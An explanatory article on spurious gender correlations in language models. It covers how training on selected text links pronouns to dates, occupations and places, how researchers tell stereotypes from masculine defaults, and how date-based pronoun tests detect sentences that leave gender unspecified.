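# Spurious gender correlations in language models and the harms they cause

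## What a spurious gender correlation is and how it differs from a stereotype

A spurious gender correlation is a link that a language model has learned between gender and a word or other feature of a text that gives no real information about gender for the task at hand. Suppose a model is more likely to write "he" in a sentence that contains the date 1953 than in the same sentence with the date 2013. People of every gender lived in both years, so the date does not help identify the gender of the person described, yet it affects the model's choice of pronoun. Such links matter because language models translate documents, write summaries about people and sort job applications, tasks in which they must choose gendered words or may treat people differently because of them.

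Researchers use several names for these links. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote of "gendered correlations" and avoided the word "bias" because they considered it subjective and specific to a culture, whereas they were measuring associations between words. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) uses "spurious gender-markings" for genders that appear in a translation but not in the source text. Many writers call the links stereotypes, which is often right, but some of them match no belief that anyone holds.

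### How a model arrives at a pronoun

A language model is a program that predicts words. Developers train it on a very large body of text. At each position in that text, the model assigns a probability to every word it could produce, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the word that actually appears there more probable. The models behind chatbots predict the next word from the words before it. An older family of models, of which Google's BERT is the best known, predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides.

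A language model learns which pronouns to use from whatever regularities improve its predictions, not from explicit rules. In an invented example, "the engineer said that" is followed in the training text by "he" 70 times in a hundred, "she" 20 times and "they" 10 times. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, so the average penalty is lowest when the model assigns these pronouns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the software that turns probabilities into text then always picks the most likely word, it will produce "he" every time, even though "he" appears in only 70 per cent of the training examples.

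McMilin (2022) pointed out in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* that a reader would accept any of several pronouns in many sentences, but only one exact word minimises the penalty in training. The model can therefore reduce its penalty by using any part of the text that makes one pronoun more likely, even where no human could know the answer.

### How languages mark gender

Most English nouns for people don't specify gender ("doctor", "teacher", "friend"), though some do ("uncle", "mother"). The pronouns "he" and "she" specify it, but singular "they" does not. Turkish uses a single pronoun, "o", for all three, as do Finnish ("hän") and Indonesian ("dia"). *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) calls these genderless languages and contrasts them with "natural gender languages" such as English.

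German marks gender more than English does. Every German noun has a grammatical gender, even nouns for things (the word for "table" is masculine), and articles and adjectives change to match. Words for occupations usually come in pairs, such as "Arzt" for a male doctor and "Ärztin" for a female one. The masculine form has also long been used for a doctor whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, so "Arzt" is weaker evidence of a man than "Ärztin" is of a woman.

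These differences show up in translation, because the target language may require information that the source lacks. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, gave DeepL and Google Translate two Finnish sentences about a doctor and a nurse, both with the pronoun "hän". The output in February 2025 was "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Translating "The professor helped the kid" from English to Spanish requires choosing a form for each noun, and Savoldi and colleagues list three options: masculine, feminine and a newer neutral ending. German nouns often show a person's gender, but errors can still occur when German is the source. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) includes a German sentence with clear gender markers for which Google Translate still produced the masculine "El gerente" (the manager).

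### Four sentences that call for different verdicts

A model may write "he" or "she" for quite different reasons, and the pronoun alone does not reveal which one was at work.

| Sentence | Pronoun a model may favour | Does the text bear on this person's gender? | Is there a matching belief in society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." | "he", more so for earlier dates | No | No |
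| "The nurse said ___ was tired." | "she" | Only through the share of women among nurses | Yes, a stereotype |
| "Someone left ___ umbrella behind." | "his" | No | None about umbrellas; "he" serves as the general form |
| "The patient went into labour and ___ called the midwife." | "she" | Yes, very strongly | The inference does not need one |

The sentence about 1953 comes from McMilin, who built a test from similar statements and found that the date affected which pronoun the model chose. This is an unspecified task, meaning that nothing in the input determines the right answer. McMilin distinguishes it from the better-known problem of shortcuts. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them is taking a shortcut, because the cow is in the picture but the grass is easier to learn. Nothing in the 1953 sentence indicates gender, so the model falls back on the date as what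 McMilin calls a "method of last resort". The date is also not evidence of gender in the way that grass is evidence of cows, since the two genders are spread evenly over the years.

A stereotype is a belief about a gender that is widely shared in a society, whether or not any model has learned it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) stress in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* that psychologists locate stereotypes in people's minds. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2022) add in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* that a stereotype must be well known in its setting. "Nurses are women" meets both conditions, but no comparable belief connects 1953 with boys.

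Labour differs because the patient's sex is part of the reason the word appears in the sentence. In McMilin's causal terms, gender shapes both the surrounding text and the pronoun, so the text carries information about which pronoun is likely. Even this inference can fail, since some trans men and non-binary people give birth. Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, similarly warns against treating "mother" as though it meant, as a matter of fact, the parent who was pregnant. Going into labour is strong evidence of the patient's gender, while a gender cue in the strict sense, such as "her" referring to the patient, settles the question within the text.

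Using evidence about gender and leaving gender open when there is none are separate abilities. Zahraei and Emami wrote sentences to test both. In an Indonesian one, Isabella likes sport, Ali likes music, and "dia" wants to become a professional athlete, which points to Isabella and so to "she". In a Turkish one, a daughter and a son both work and "o" is tired, so "o" could be either of them. A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 got 89 per cent of the sentences with a clue right but only 36 per cent of the whole set, so it got almost none of the sentences without a clue right. The marking may explain part of this failure, because the reference answer was "one" ("one is tired") rather than the more natural "they".

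A stereotype sometimes overrides an explicit gender cue. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model continued a story that began with "the nurse and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male, but a minority did not. In one, the nurse became a woman called Sarah, with a man called Marcus watching her sleep.

### Telling a masculine default from a stereotype

A masculine default is a model's tendency to choose masculine forms when nothing in the text indicates gender. It is easy to mistake for stereotyping because either could explain why a model uses "he" for an engineer. Occupations that people associate with women make it possible to distinguish the two, since stereotyping would lead to "she" and a masculine default would lead to "he".

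Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested four small open models that take images as well as text. They generated 60 pictures of faceless workers in each of 15 occupations and discarded any with a visible sign of gender. When asked to describe the pictures, three of the models almost always wrote "the person". When forced to answer "male" or "female", the models chose "male" for 88 to 97 per cent of the hairdressers, although 92 per cent of hairdressers in the United States are women. For babysitters the range was 72 to 97 per cent. One model, shown a florist, wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and then answered "male". Stereotypes still had some effect, since the models labelled make-up artists female and three of the four labelled most of the nurses female. But no majority-male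 occupation was labelled mostly female. Forced guesses from small models are a poor guide to how often a large model would write "he" in ordinary use. They are good evidence, though, that defaulting to male is different from following a stereotype, because the models labelled most hairdressers male even though the stereotypical hairdresser is a woman.

Text models show a similar gap between the gender associations they give when asked and the people they write about. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), five general-purpose models gave answers close to those of human survey respondents in four countries when asked directly about gender (average correlation 0.81). When the prompts did not ask about gender, six of the eight models in the full study shifted significantly towards men.

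A model's default to masculine forms can also hide a stereotype. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in European languages, first estimates a model's general preference for masculine forms in a language, then measures how far sentences about a particular stereotype depart from it. Suppose the general masculine rate is 0.60 and the rate for sentences that express the stereotype "women are neat" is 0.45. The 0.45 alone looks close to even-handed, but compared with the general rate it shows a lean of 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 towards the stereotype.

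Even a model's default rate depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models favoured "they" more and "he" less when prompts contained instructions and a reference to gender. Reports of a default rate should therefore include the wording of the prompt.

An alternative approach classifies errors using labour statistics. *Gender bias in machine learning* classes a masculine translation of "the plumber" as under-representation, because 98 per cent of British plumbers are men, and a masculine translation of "the professor" as a stereotype, because only 56 per cent of professors are. Errors that neither category explains count as algorithmic. This scheme usefully checks outputs against real-world data, but it cannot distinguish a stereotype about professors from a general tendency to use masculine forms, since both would produce the same translation.

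### Why the categories overlap

Reading "nurse" as "she" is a stereotype. In a sentence about one particular nurse, it is also a spurious correlation, because the share of women among nurses does not determine that person's gender. A hospital could reasonably use job titles to estimate how many of its staff are women, but a translator could not reasonably use a job title to decide whether a particular nurse is "he" or "she".

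Whether a date helps predict gender also depends on the task. When a model has to restore a damaged page from a 1953 newspaper, the date helps predict a missing pronoun if newspapers that year wrote more about men than about women. But the date is useless for choosing a pronoun for a teenager about whom nothing else is known. Training resembles the newspaper task, while most people who use a model mean to ask the second kind of question.

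Machine-learning researchers have never agreed on a single test for what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two things vary together although neither causes the other, either by chance or because a third thing drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on causation. More common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it failed on new data (44 per cent of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36 per cent), did harm (28 per cent) or was one that a human would not use (18 per cent). Many papers gave more than one reason.

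The four objections apply differently to the two main examples. The nurse link holds up fairly well on new American data, and a human guesser would use it too, so the remaining objections are that it does harm and is irrelevant to the individual. The date link is irrelevant, and any human guesser would find it absurd, but its harm is harder to identify. Bell and Wang mention an even less harmful case. In a popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95 per cent of the blond people are women, so a model trained to recognise hair colour tends to use gender as a clue. They accept that researchers call this correlation spurious but doubt that it does much damage to how anyone is portrayed.

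Some correlations are hard to classify as either spurious or stereotypical. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, measured the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models. The more abstract a term was, the more strongly the models associated it with men. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most feminine tenth of the terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. Verbs and adverbs were more strongly associated with men than nouns were. Hardly anyone would say that adverbs are masculine, so by the usual test this is not a stereotype. Guilbeault and Desikan nevertheless connect the pattern to familiar stereotypes, such as the picture of men as rational and active and of women as warm and bodily. The average correlation was −0.17, so abstractness accounts for about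 3 per cent of the variation in gender association. That is far too little to predict the gender association of any single word, but the pattern recurs across the whole vocabulary.

One way to handle disagreement over which correlations count as stereotypes is to look for correlations first and judge them afterwards. Webster and colleagues gave models sentences with two gaps, such as "[PERSON] studied [BLANK] at college". They filled the first gap with names common for one gender and recorded which words the models put in the second gap significantly more often for women or for men. The words that differed by gender included the subjects art and music and the activities cooking, reading and playing. This method needs no list of stereotypes in advance, but someone still has to decide which of the correlations it finds are stereotypes.

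### Norwegian salmon and the trouble with stereotype tests

Much of the evidence on stereotypes in language models comes from benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of test items. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four of them and argued that many items don't measure stereotypes. The title refers to an item from a benchmark called StereoSet, which opens with "I really like Norweigan salmon" (the misspelling is in the original) and offers two continuations. In one, an exchange student excels in art shows and drama; in the other, the student is the star of the football team. The benchmark labels the item as a test of racial stereotypes and counts the artistic student as the stereotypical choice. But Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, and neither continuation has anything to do with the opening sentence, which is about a fish. A model's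 preference between the two can therefore only be called a correlation of some kind.

Another flawed test item contrasts a caring mother with a mean mother. If a model prefers "caring," that shows only that it associates mothers with care more than with cruelty. To detect the socially harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, the test would have to keep the adjective and change the parent.

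Blodgett and colleagues coded samples of about a hundred items from each benchmark. The share without flaws ranged from 0 per cent in one part of StereoSet to 58 per cent in Winogender, a set of sentences about pronouns and occupations. Ignoring basic errors of language and consistency only changed the range to between 7 and 59 per cent. The gender tests built on occupations did better than the crowd-written tests, so the critique weakens the evidence on gender less than the evidence on race or nationality. Blodgett and colleagues also point out that CrowS-Pairs corrects its scores for how common each group word is, which makes comparisons between sentences fairer but can hide a model's overall preference for male pronouns.

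The opposite mistake is to treat every difference between women and men as a stereotype. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work for this, and their survey supports the criticism, since no participant linked keyboards with either gender.

Devinney's objection goes deeper than that of Blodgett and colleagues, who ask benchmark builders to define what they measure. Devinney argues that language research has largely ignored how stereotyping works, and that a list of associations cannot capture it. Drawing on the cultural theorists Richard Dyer and Stuart Hall, Devinney describes stereotyping as something that reduces people to a few exaggerated traits, divides the normal from the deviant and keeps existing power in place. In one StereoSet item, the stereotype is that girls are more "soft" than boys, and its opposite is that they are more "determined". Devinney argues that the second answer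 can stereotype girls too. It can imply that girls need determination because they lack boys' natural ability, and it feeds the demand that women be both gentle and relentlessly driven. On this view, no one can cleanly separate harmless associations from stereotypes without knowing who is speaking about whom, and where.

The argument is persuasive about "soft" and "determined". But it comes from an opinion paper, which recommends better habits, such as reporting who the annotators were, and doesn't offer a new measure. The argument also mostly doesn't apply to the date example, because a link between 1953 and "he" doesn't reduce anyone to a trait, and we don't need a theory of power to explain why it can be wrong.

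### Three kinds of harm

Representational harm comes from how a system portrays, names or leaves out a group. Calling every nurse "she" is stereotyping, and so is calling every surgeon "he". The second is also what Dev and colleagues call erasure, because it leaves out women surgeons, however few there are.

Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, money or opportunities unfairly. Bell and Wang cite Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which ranked women's CVs lower after training on CVs that came mostly from men.

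Quality-of-service harm arises when a system works less well for one group than for another. Savoldi and colleagues give the example of translation, where people who need feminine forms face extra revision and cost before the text is right.

A spurious correlation can do harm even when there is no stereotype behind it. For example, a model that leans towards "he" for earlier dates could make most of the characters in its stories about the past men. When it writes about real people from those years, it would use the wrong pronoun mostly for women.

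## How training data produces the correlation

The standard training objective, set out in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), is to minimize a penalty summed over every word of a text. The penalty does not depend on why one word tends to follow another, so a language model learns any link between gender and another word that lowers the total.

### What lowers the penalty

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) derives the rule behind the engineer example, that the best prediction matches the frequency in the training text. If a context occurs N times and "she" follows it in a share y of those cases, a model that gives "she" the probability x incurs a total penalty of

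−N·y·ln x − N·(1 − y)·ln(1 − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = y. Using a feature therefore lowers the penalty whenever "she" is more frequent in texts with the feature than in texts without it, because a model that uses the feature can match both frequencies instead of predicting their average.

The usual measure of such a link is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. If "nurse" and "she" appear together twice as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 2. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared PMI in the training text of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, with the models' preferences between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The two were uncorrelated before training but had a consistent positive correlation from step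 2,000 onwards, even after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pre-training, the long first stage on general text, and later stages changed it little. The sentences came from StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and covered many kinds of bias, so the result is better evidence that models' preferences track word co-occurrence than that models have learned any particular stereotype.

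Word frequencies in the training data don't fully explain a model's gender choices. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares two kinds of model trained on the same data. Models that predict a hidden word from the words on both sides chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than models that predict the next word. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation systems, one model's masculine choices mostly matched the more common form of the word in its training data (221 of 243 in Spanish). But none of the systems' choices closely followed the gender ratio of each word in the data, which suggests that the systems had learned a general preference for masculine forms instead of a separate ratio for each word. The formula above describes the target of training, which a real model only approximates.

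### Shortcuts and last resorts

In "the nurse and his partner", the word "his" tells us the nurse's gender, so a model that guesses it from the occupation is using a shortcut, like a model that recognizes cows by the grass around them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, compares such shortcuts to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane".

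A model can keep relying on a shortcut even when it has a perfect clue to the right answer. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each containing a perfect clue, a shortcut that agreed with the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, and 298 random numbers. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the perfect clue's. The classifier got every training example right, but on new data in which the shortcut agreed with the answer only 10 per cent of the time, it got fewer than 40 per cent right, which is worse than guessing.

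Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure moves towards the one that separates the two classes using the smallest weights. The shortcut feature has large values, so it needs only a small weight, which is why the classifier relied on it. The classifier then handled the exceptions by memorising their random numbers, which did not help on new examples. Puli and colleagues found the same reliance on shortcuts in neural networks, though their proof covers only the linear case.

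*Words as Difference Makers* is more optimistic. It argues that training on enough examples guards against accidental relationships, because a rule based on the feature that makes the difference gets every case right and an accidental rule eventually fails. Puli and colleagues' experiment shows that a model trained on a limited sample may not learn such a rule even when one exists. The argument also depends on the input containing a feature that makes the difference.

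The sentence about 1953 contains no such feature, so a model uses the date as a last resort. McMilin suspects that such gaps are common in training, particularly near the start of a text, where a model that processes words from left to right has few earlier ones to use. McMilin had no direct access to how most of the models were trained, so this is a presumption.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created a similar situation using 20,000 invented people whose surnames were linked to attributes such as birthplace. The surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then trained models to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training data. As ρ rose, the models gave that answer less often, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with a hundred million. The experiment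 shows a model answering from a group-level correlation when it has no facts about the individual, although it did not involve gender.

An occupation can serve as either kind of clue. In "The male nurse said ___ was tired", the words "male" and "nurse" point to different pronouns. Without "male", the occupation is the only clue, and McMilin suggests that the missing information may strengthen the link between occupation and gender.

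### How selection links gender to time

The share of women among nurses explains the link between nurses and "she", but no such imbalance explains the link between dates and pronouns. McMilin's explanation is selection bias, and it uses a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The graph has five variables:

- G, a person's gender
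- W, a gender-neutral fact such as the year or the place
- S, which is 1 if the person's text enters the dataset and 0 if it doesn't
- X, the text the model reads
- Y, the pronoun it has to predict

In the world, gender (G) and year (W) are independent, so the year gives no information about a person's gender. But both influence S. An earlier paper, *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), describes the route as "access". People generally need resources to become notable enough for a Wikipedia biography, and women's access to resources has become less unequal over time. Year and gender therefore jointly affect who gets a biography. A model trained on the biographies learns only from people for whom S = 1.

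Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider. Looking only at cases where a collider has one particular value usually makes its causes correlated, even if they were independent before. In an invented example, there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each of two years, and an encyclopedia admits them at different rates.

| Year | Men admitted | Women admitted | Share of "she" among biographies |
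|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 ÷ 60 = 17% |
| 2000 | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |

Suppose a model must predict one pronoun in each biography. If it ignores the year, its best choice is to give "she" a probability of 50 ÷ 160, or 31 per cent, and its average penalty is 0.621. If it uses the year, the average penalty falls by about 5 per cent, to 0.590. Training therefore favours learning to use the year, although in the population "she" would be right half the time in both years, so using the year would not lower the penalty.

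Selection produces a masculine default whenever it favours men overall, but it links the pronoun to the date only if the ratio between men's and women's admission rates changes over time. If the encyclopedia admitted 5 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women in both years, the share of "she" would be 17 per cent in both. The date would then not help predict the pronoun, and the model would learn to favour "he" at every date.

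McMilin applies the same reasoning to places and to Reddit, where the way moderators run a forum may affect how many women take part, even if the topic has nothing to do with gender.

### The structural equations

McMilin also wrote the graph as equations to show when selection matters. N(0, 1) is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and α is a scaling factor set to 10.

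- G = α · N(0, 1)
- W = (α/2) · N(0, 1)
- S = 1 if W + G + N(0, 1) > 2α, and 0 otherwise
- X = W + γG + N(0, 1)
- Y = γX + G + N(0, 1)

Gender is a continuous number here only for convenience. The selection rule keeps only the few per cent of cases in which W and G have a high sum. A kept case with a low W must have a high G, so the two are negatively correlated among the kept cases. If high G stands for men and high W for later years, this matches the encyclopedia, where the men are more concentrated in the earlier years.

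The number γ determines whether the task is specified. For an unspecified task, γ = 0, so the text contains only W plus noise and the pronoun depends only on G and noise. Text and pronoun are uncorrelated in the full population, but the equations imply that selection creates a correlation of about −0.66 in the selected sample.

For a well-specified task, γ = 1, so the text carries information about gender and directly influences the pronoun. The correlation between text and pronoun is about 0.97 in the population and about 0.85 after selection. W and G are as strongly linked in the selected sample as before, but that link has little effect on the prediction because the text contains better information. This is why a model might shift its pronoun with the date in a sentence about "a teenager" but not in one about "a girl".

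The equations show that selection alone can produce a date effect, but not that it causes the effect in any trained model. The graph links time to the pronoun only through who gets selected. But writers used "he" for people in general more freely in the past than they do now, which could link early dates to "he" without any selection of people. The date effects McMilin measured in real models are compatible with both explanations.

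### When more data cannot help

A larger encyclopedia compiled by the same rules would have the same distortion. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved when a researcher can recover the population distribution from selected data. The researcher wants P(Y | X), the distribution of the answer given the input in the whole population, but has only P(Y | X, S = 1), the distribution among cases that entered the dataset. Without outside data or further assumptions, recovery is possible if and only if S is independent of Y given X. This means that cases with the same input must be equally likely to enter the dataset, whatever their answers.

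An encyclopedia that selected people by year and ignored gender would meet the condition, and its share of "she" for each year would match the share of women in that year's population. The invented encyclopedia doesn't meet it, because women from 1900 were less likely to be included than men from that year.

The proof of impossibility uses two different worlds that produce identical data. The 60 biographies from 1900 could come from a world with 1,000 men and 1,000 women in which the encyclopedia admitted 5 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women. They could equally come from a world with 1,000 men and 200 women in which it admitted 5 per cent of each. Both worlds yield biographies of 50 men and 10 women. No method that uses only the biographies can distinguish the two worlds, however many biographies it has.

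McMilin's unspecified task fails the condition too. The only path from the text to the pronoun goes back to the year, then to selection, then through gender. Gender affects both selection (S) and the pronoun (Y), and the text contains nothing about gender that could explain the connection.

Outside data can change the answer. Bareinboim and colleagues show that recovery becomes possible with a further set of variables C, if S is independent of Y given X and C, and if researchers have measured C together with X in the whole population. The formula is then

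P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) · P(c | x), summed over the values c.

In the encyclopedia, C can be gender. The biographies show which pronoun goes with each gender, and a census shows that half the people in 1900 were women, which gives "she" a probability of one half. This estimate comes almost entirely from the census. The admission rates would also be enough, since 10 ÷ 0.01 and 50 ÷ 0.05 both equal 1,000, but Bareinboim and colleagues note that these rates are often impossible to obtain. A developer who trains on a large part of the web is unlikely to know them for every year, place and topic.

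Assumptions about the shape of the data can sometimes replace outside data. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the average effect of a treatment from a selected sample. Any two candidate populations with different average effects must also differ in the part that the researcher can observe. Some families of smooth distributions satisfy this condition because the observed part of the distribution determines the rest. The result doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which allowed no such assumptions. It offers little help with pronouns, because it assumes continuous outcomes and the choice between "he" and "she" is discrete.

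### Irrelevant and necessary features

The unwanted features discussed so far are ones a model should ignore, but Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers also call some features spurious that a model needs. For example, the director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive. The word "not" doesn't determine that by itself either, but a model has to take it into account to judge the review correctly.

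Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to distinguish irrelevant features from necessary spurious ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if we replaced the feature with something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different right answer would change that answer to the one being studied. The further a feature's sufficiency falls below 1, the more spurious it is under their definition. An irrelevant feature scores low on both measures, while a necessary spurious feature has high necessity but low sufficiency.

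Gendered words can be necessary in this sense. In one of McMilin's test sentences, a doctor tells a woman that ___ would be at risk without a vaccination. Replacing "woman" with "man" changes the correct pronoun. In another, the doctor tells the woman that ___ would be on vacation next week. The pronoun refers to the doctor, so the same replacement should not change it. A model therefore has to use the rest of the sentence to determine whether "woman" matters, whereas it should ignore a date in both sentences.

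Joshi and colleagues tested the consequences on a standard task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added "!!" to some examples, mostly ones with the answer "neither", as an irrelevant feature, and used the overlap in words between the two sentences as a necessary one. They then balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the answer, trained a model on one group of examples and tested it on the other. Performance was similar in both groups for the exclamation marks. But even with the balanced data, models trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while low-overlap pairs often require facts about the world.

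Removing the features from the model's internal representation gave a similar contrast. Removing the exclamation marks did little harm, but accuracy on the hardest group of examples fell sharply once the procedure had largely erased word overlap. By analogy, erasing all information about gender from a model could remove both its reliance on dates and its ability to use the word "woman" when the sentence requires it. Joshi and colleagues did not test pronouns, so their results don't measure how much of that ability a model would lose.

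### Two meanings of "spurious"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two definitions of a spurious feature that researchers often confuse. The first, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021, counts a word as spurious if the word alone predicts the answer at all, because context can always reverse what a single word contributes. The second counts a feature as spurious if it predicts the answer in the data but changing it would not change the correct answer.

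Eisenstein uses restaurant reviews to show that whether a word predicts a review's sentiment doesn't determine whether changing the word changes the sentiment, or vice versa. Suppose that 80 per cent of pizza reviews are positive and 80 per cent of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive. Now suppose that reviewers write "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often. Each word then appears in as many positive reviews as negative ones, so no single word predicts the sentiment, but adding or removing the negation reverses it.

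The first definition is too broad for gender, since it would make "mother" a spurious clue to "she". Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that predict the answer but could be changed without changing it. The date in the encyclopedia fits this description, and so does an occupation, because replacing "nurse" with "engineer" doesn't change the gender of the person in the sentence. McMilin instead asks whether the correlation holds in the population where people use the model. By that test, the link between gender and 1953 is still spurious, but links between gender and occupation often aren't. Eisenstein concludes that no statistical test can identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the subject. For dates, the relevant knowledge is that the population was about half female in 1900.

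### The disagreement over balancing

Joshi and colleagues found that balancing the data works for irrelevant features. McMilin replies that it can't work for features like the date, which are just as irrelevant. Much of this conflict comes from a difference between the two tasks. When Joshi and colleagues made the exclamation marks useless, the two sentences still determined the answer, so the model could learn to use them instead. In the 1953 sentence, a model that can no longer use the date has only other irrelevant features to rely on, such as the place or the wording.

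McMilin's claim is also stronger than the theorem behind it supports. Dropping 40 of the 50 men from 1900 and 20 of the 60 men from 2000 would make "she" the right answer in half of the biographies for each year, so the date would no longer help lower the penalty. The theorem allows this because the figure of one half comes from outside the encyclopedia. McMilin bases the objection on that theorem, not on a balancing experiment. The objection still matters in practice because someone has to think of each neutral feature and know the true proportions for it.

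The accounts also assume different causes. Joshi and colleagues attribute irrelevant correlations to a common cause, as when search engines tend to return positive reviews of famous films, while McMilin attributes them to selection. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show that the remedy depends on the cause. When text determines the answer and a common cause links the answer to an irrelevant feature, a model's predictions should be independent of that feature across all the data. When selection creates a purely spurious link, the predictions should be independent of the feature among examples with the same right answer. Imposing the wrong condition may leave the correlation in place or discard useful information.

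A model that ignored the date completely would still give "he" a higher probability than "she". In the invented encyclopedia, its best prediction would be the overall frequency, so it would give "she" a probability of 31 per cent for every year.

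## Pronoun tests on sentences with no gendered words

A model trained on the invented encyclopedia would favour "he" at every date, and more strongly for earlier dates. Researchers test whether real models do either by giving them sentences with no gender cue and comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she". It is easy to find a preference this way but harder to work out its cause.

### Dates and places

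The usual pronoun tests name an occupation, and the share of women varies between occupations. McMilin wanted sentences that were gender-neutral in fact as well as in grammar, and so wrote the Masked Gender Challenge. Every sentence in it, including the one about 1953, follows the template "In [date or place], ___ [verb] [life stage]", as in "In Mali, ___ will be an adult". Each date appears in 60 sentences with different verbs and life stages.

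McMilin recorded the probabilities of the masculine and feminine pronouns, averaged them over the 60 sentences for each date, and fitted a straight line to each gender's averages. The difference between the two slopes measures how much the date affects the choice of pronoun. A model that favoured "he" by the same amount in every year would show no difference between the slopes, so a masculine default alone can't produce the result.

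McMilin tested models ranging from BERT, released in 2018, to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. BERT and the similar model RoBERTa can fill in a missing word directly. GPT models continue a text, so McMilin placed each sentence inside one of three short instructions to supply the missing "gendered pronoun". That wording steers a model away from "they". The test therefore compares "he" with "she" but doesn't show how often a model would produce either in ordinary use.

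The BERT and GPT families showed similar correlations between pronouns and dates. Since BERT and RoBERTa received no instructions, the instructions alone can't explain the effect. Places produced steeper slopes than dates but weaker correlations, so the results were more scattered around the line. BART and UL2, two families whose training mixes several kinds of prediction task, had the smallest slopes. McMilin speculated that this mixture leaves fewer gaps unspecified during training, but the two families also differ from the others in design and amount of training data.

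The correlations stayed about as strong from the smaller BERT to GPT-3, even though GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This is consistent with the correlations coming from the training text, since larger models trained on similarly selected text are exposed to the same link.

Later stages of training had the largest effect. These stages are supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which it learns from people's judgements of its own answers. McMilin suggested that this may be because these stages use relatively small datasets. McMilin also noted that, because of the correlation, adding a harmless-looking date to a prompt can make a particular pronoun more likely.

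### Using two dates to find sentences that leave gender open

McMilin doubted that developers could remove the date effect by adjusting what a model had learned, and instead used the effect to detect unspecified tasks. The method runs a model twice on the same sentence, once with an early date added and once with a late one, and measures how much the probability of a feminine pronoun changes. If it changes by more than half a percentage point, the method classifies the sentence as leaving gender unspecified.

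McMilin tried this on an extended version of Winogender, in which each sentence mentions a worker and another person. The 480 sentences combine 60 occupations, four ways of naming the other person ("the man", "the woman", "someone" or a term such as "the patient") and two possible referents for the pronoun. The text determines the pronoun's gender only in the 120 sentences where the pronoun refers to "the man" or "the woman".

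In the earlier pair of sentences about a doctor and a woman, changing the date shifted RoBERTa-large's probability by 0.5 points when the pronoun referred to the woman and by 18.8 points when it referred to the doctor. For the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the shifts were 0.0 and 19.0 points. The method therefore detected whether the word "woman" determined the pronoun's gender, not just whether the word appeared in the sentence.

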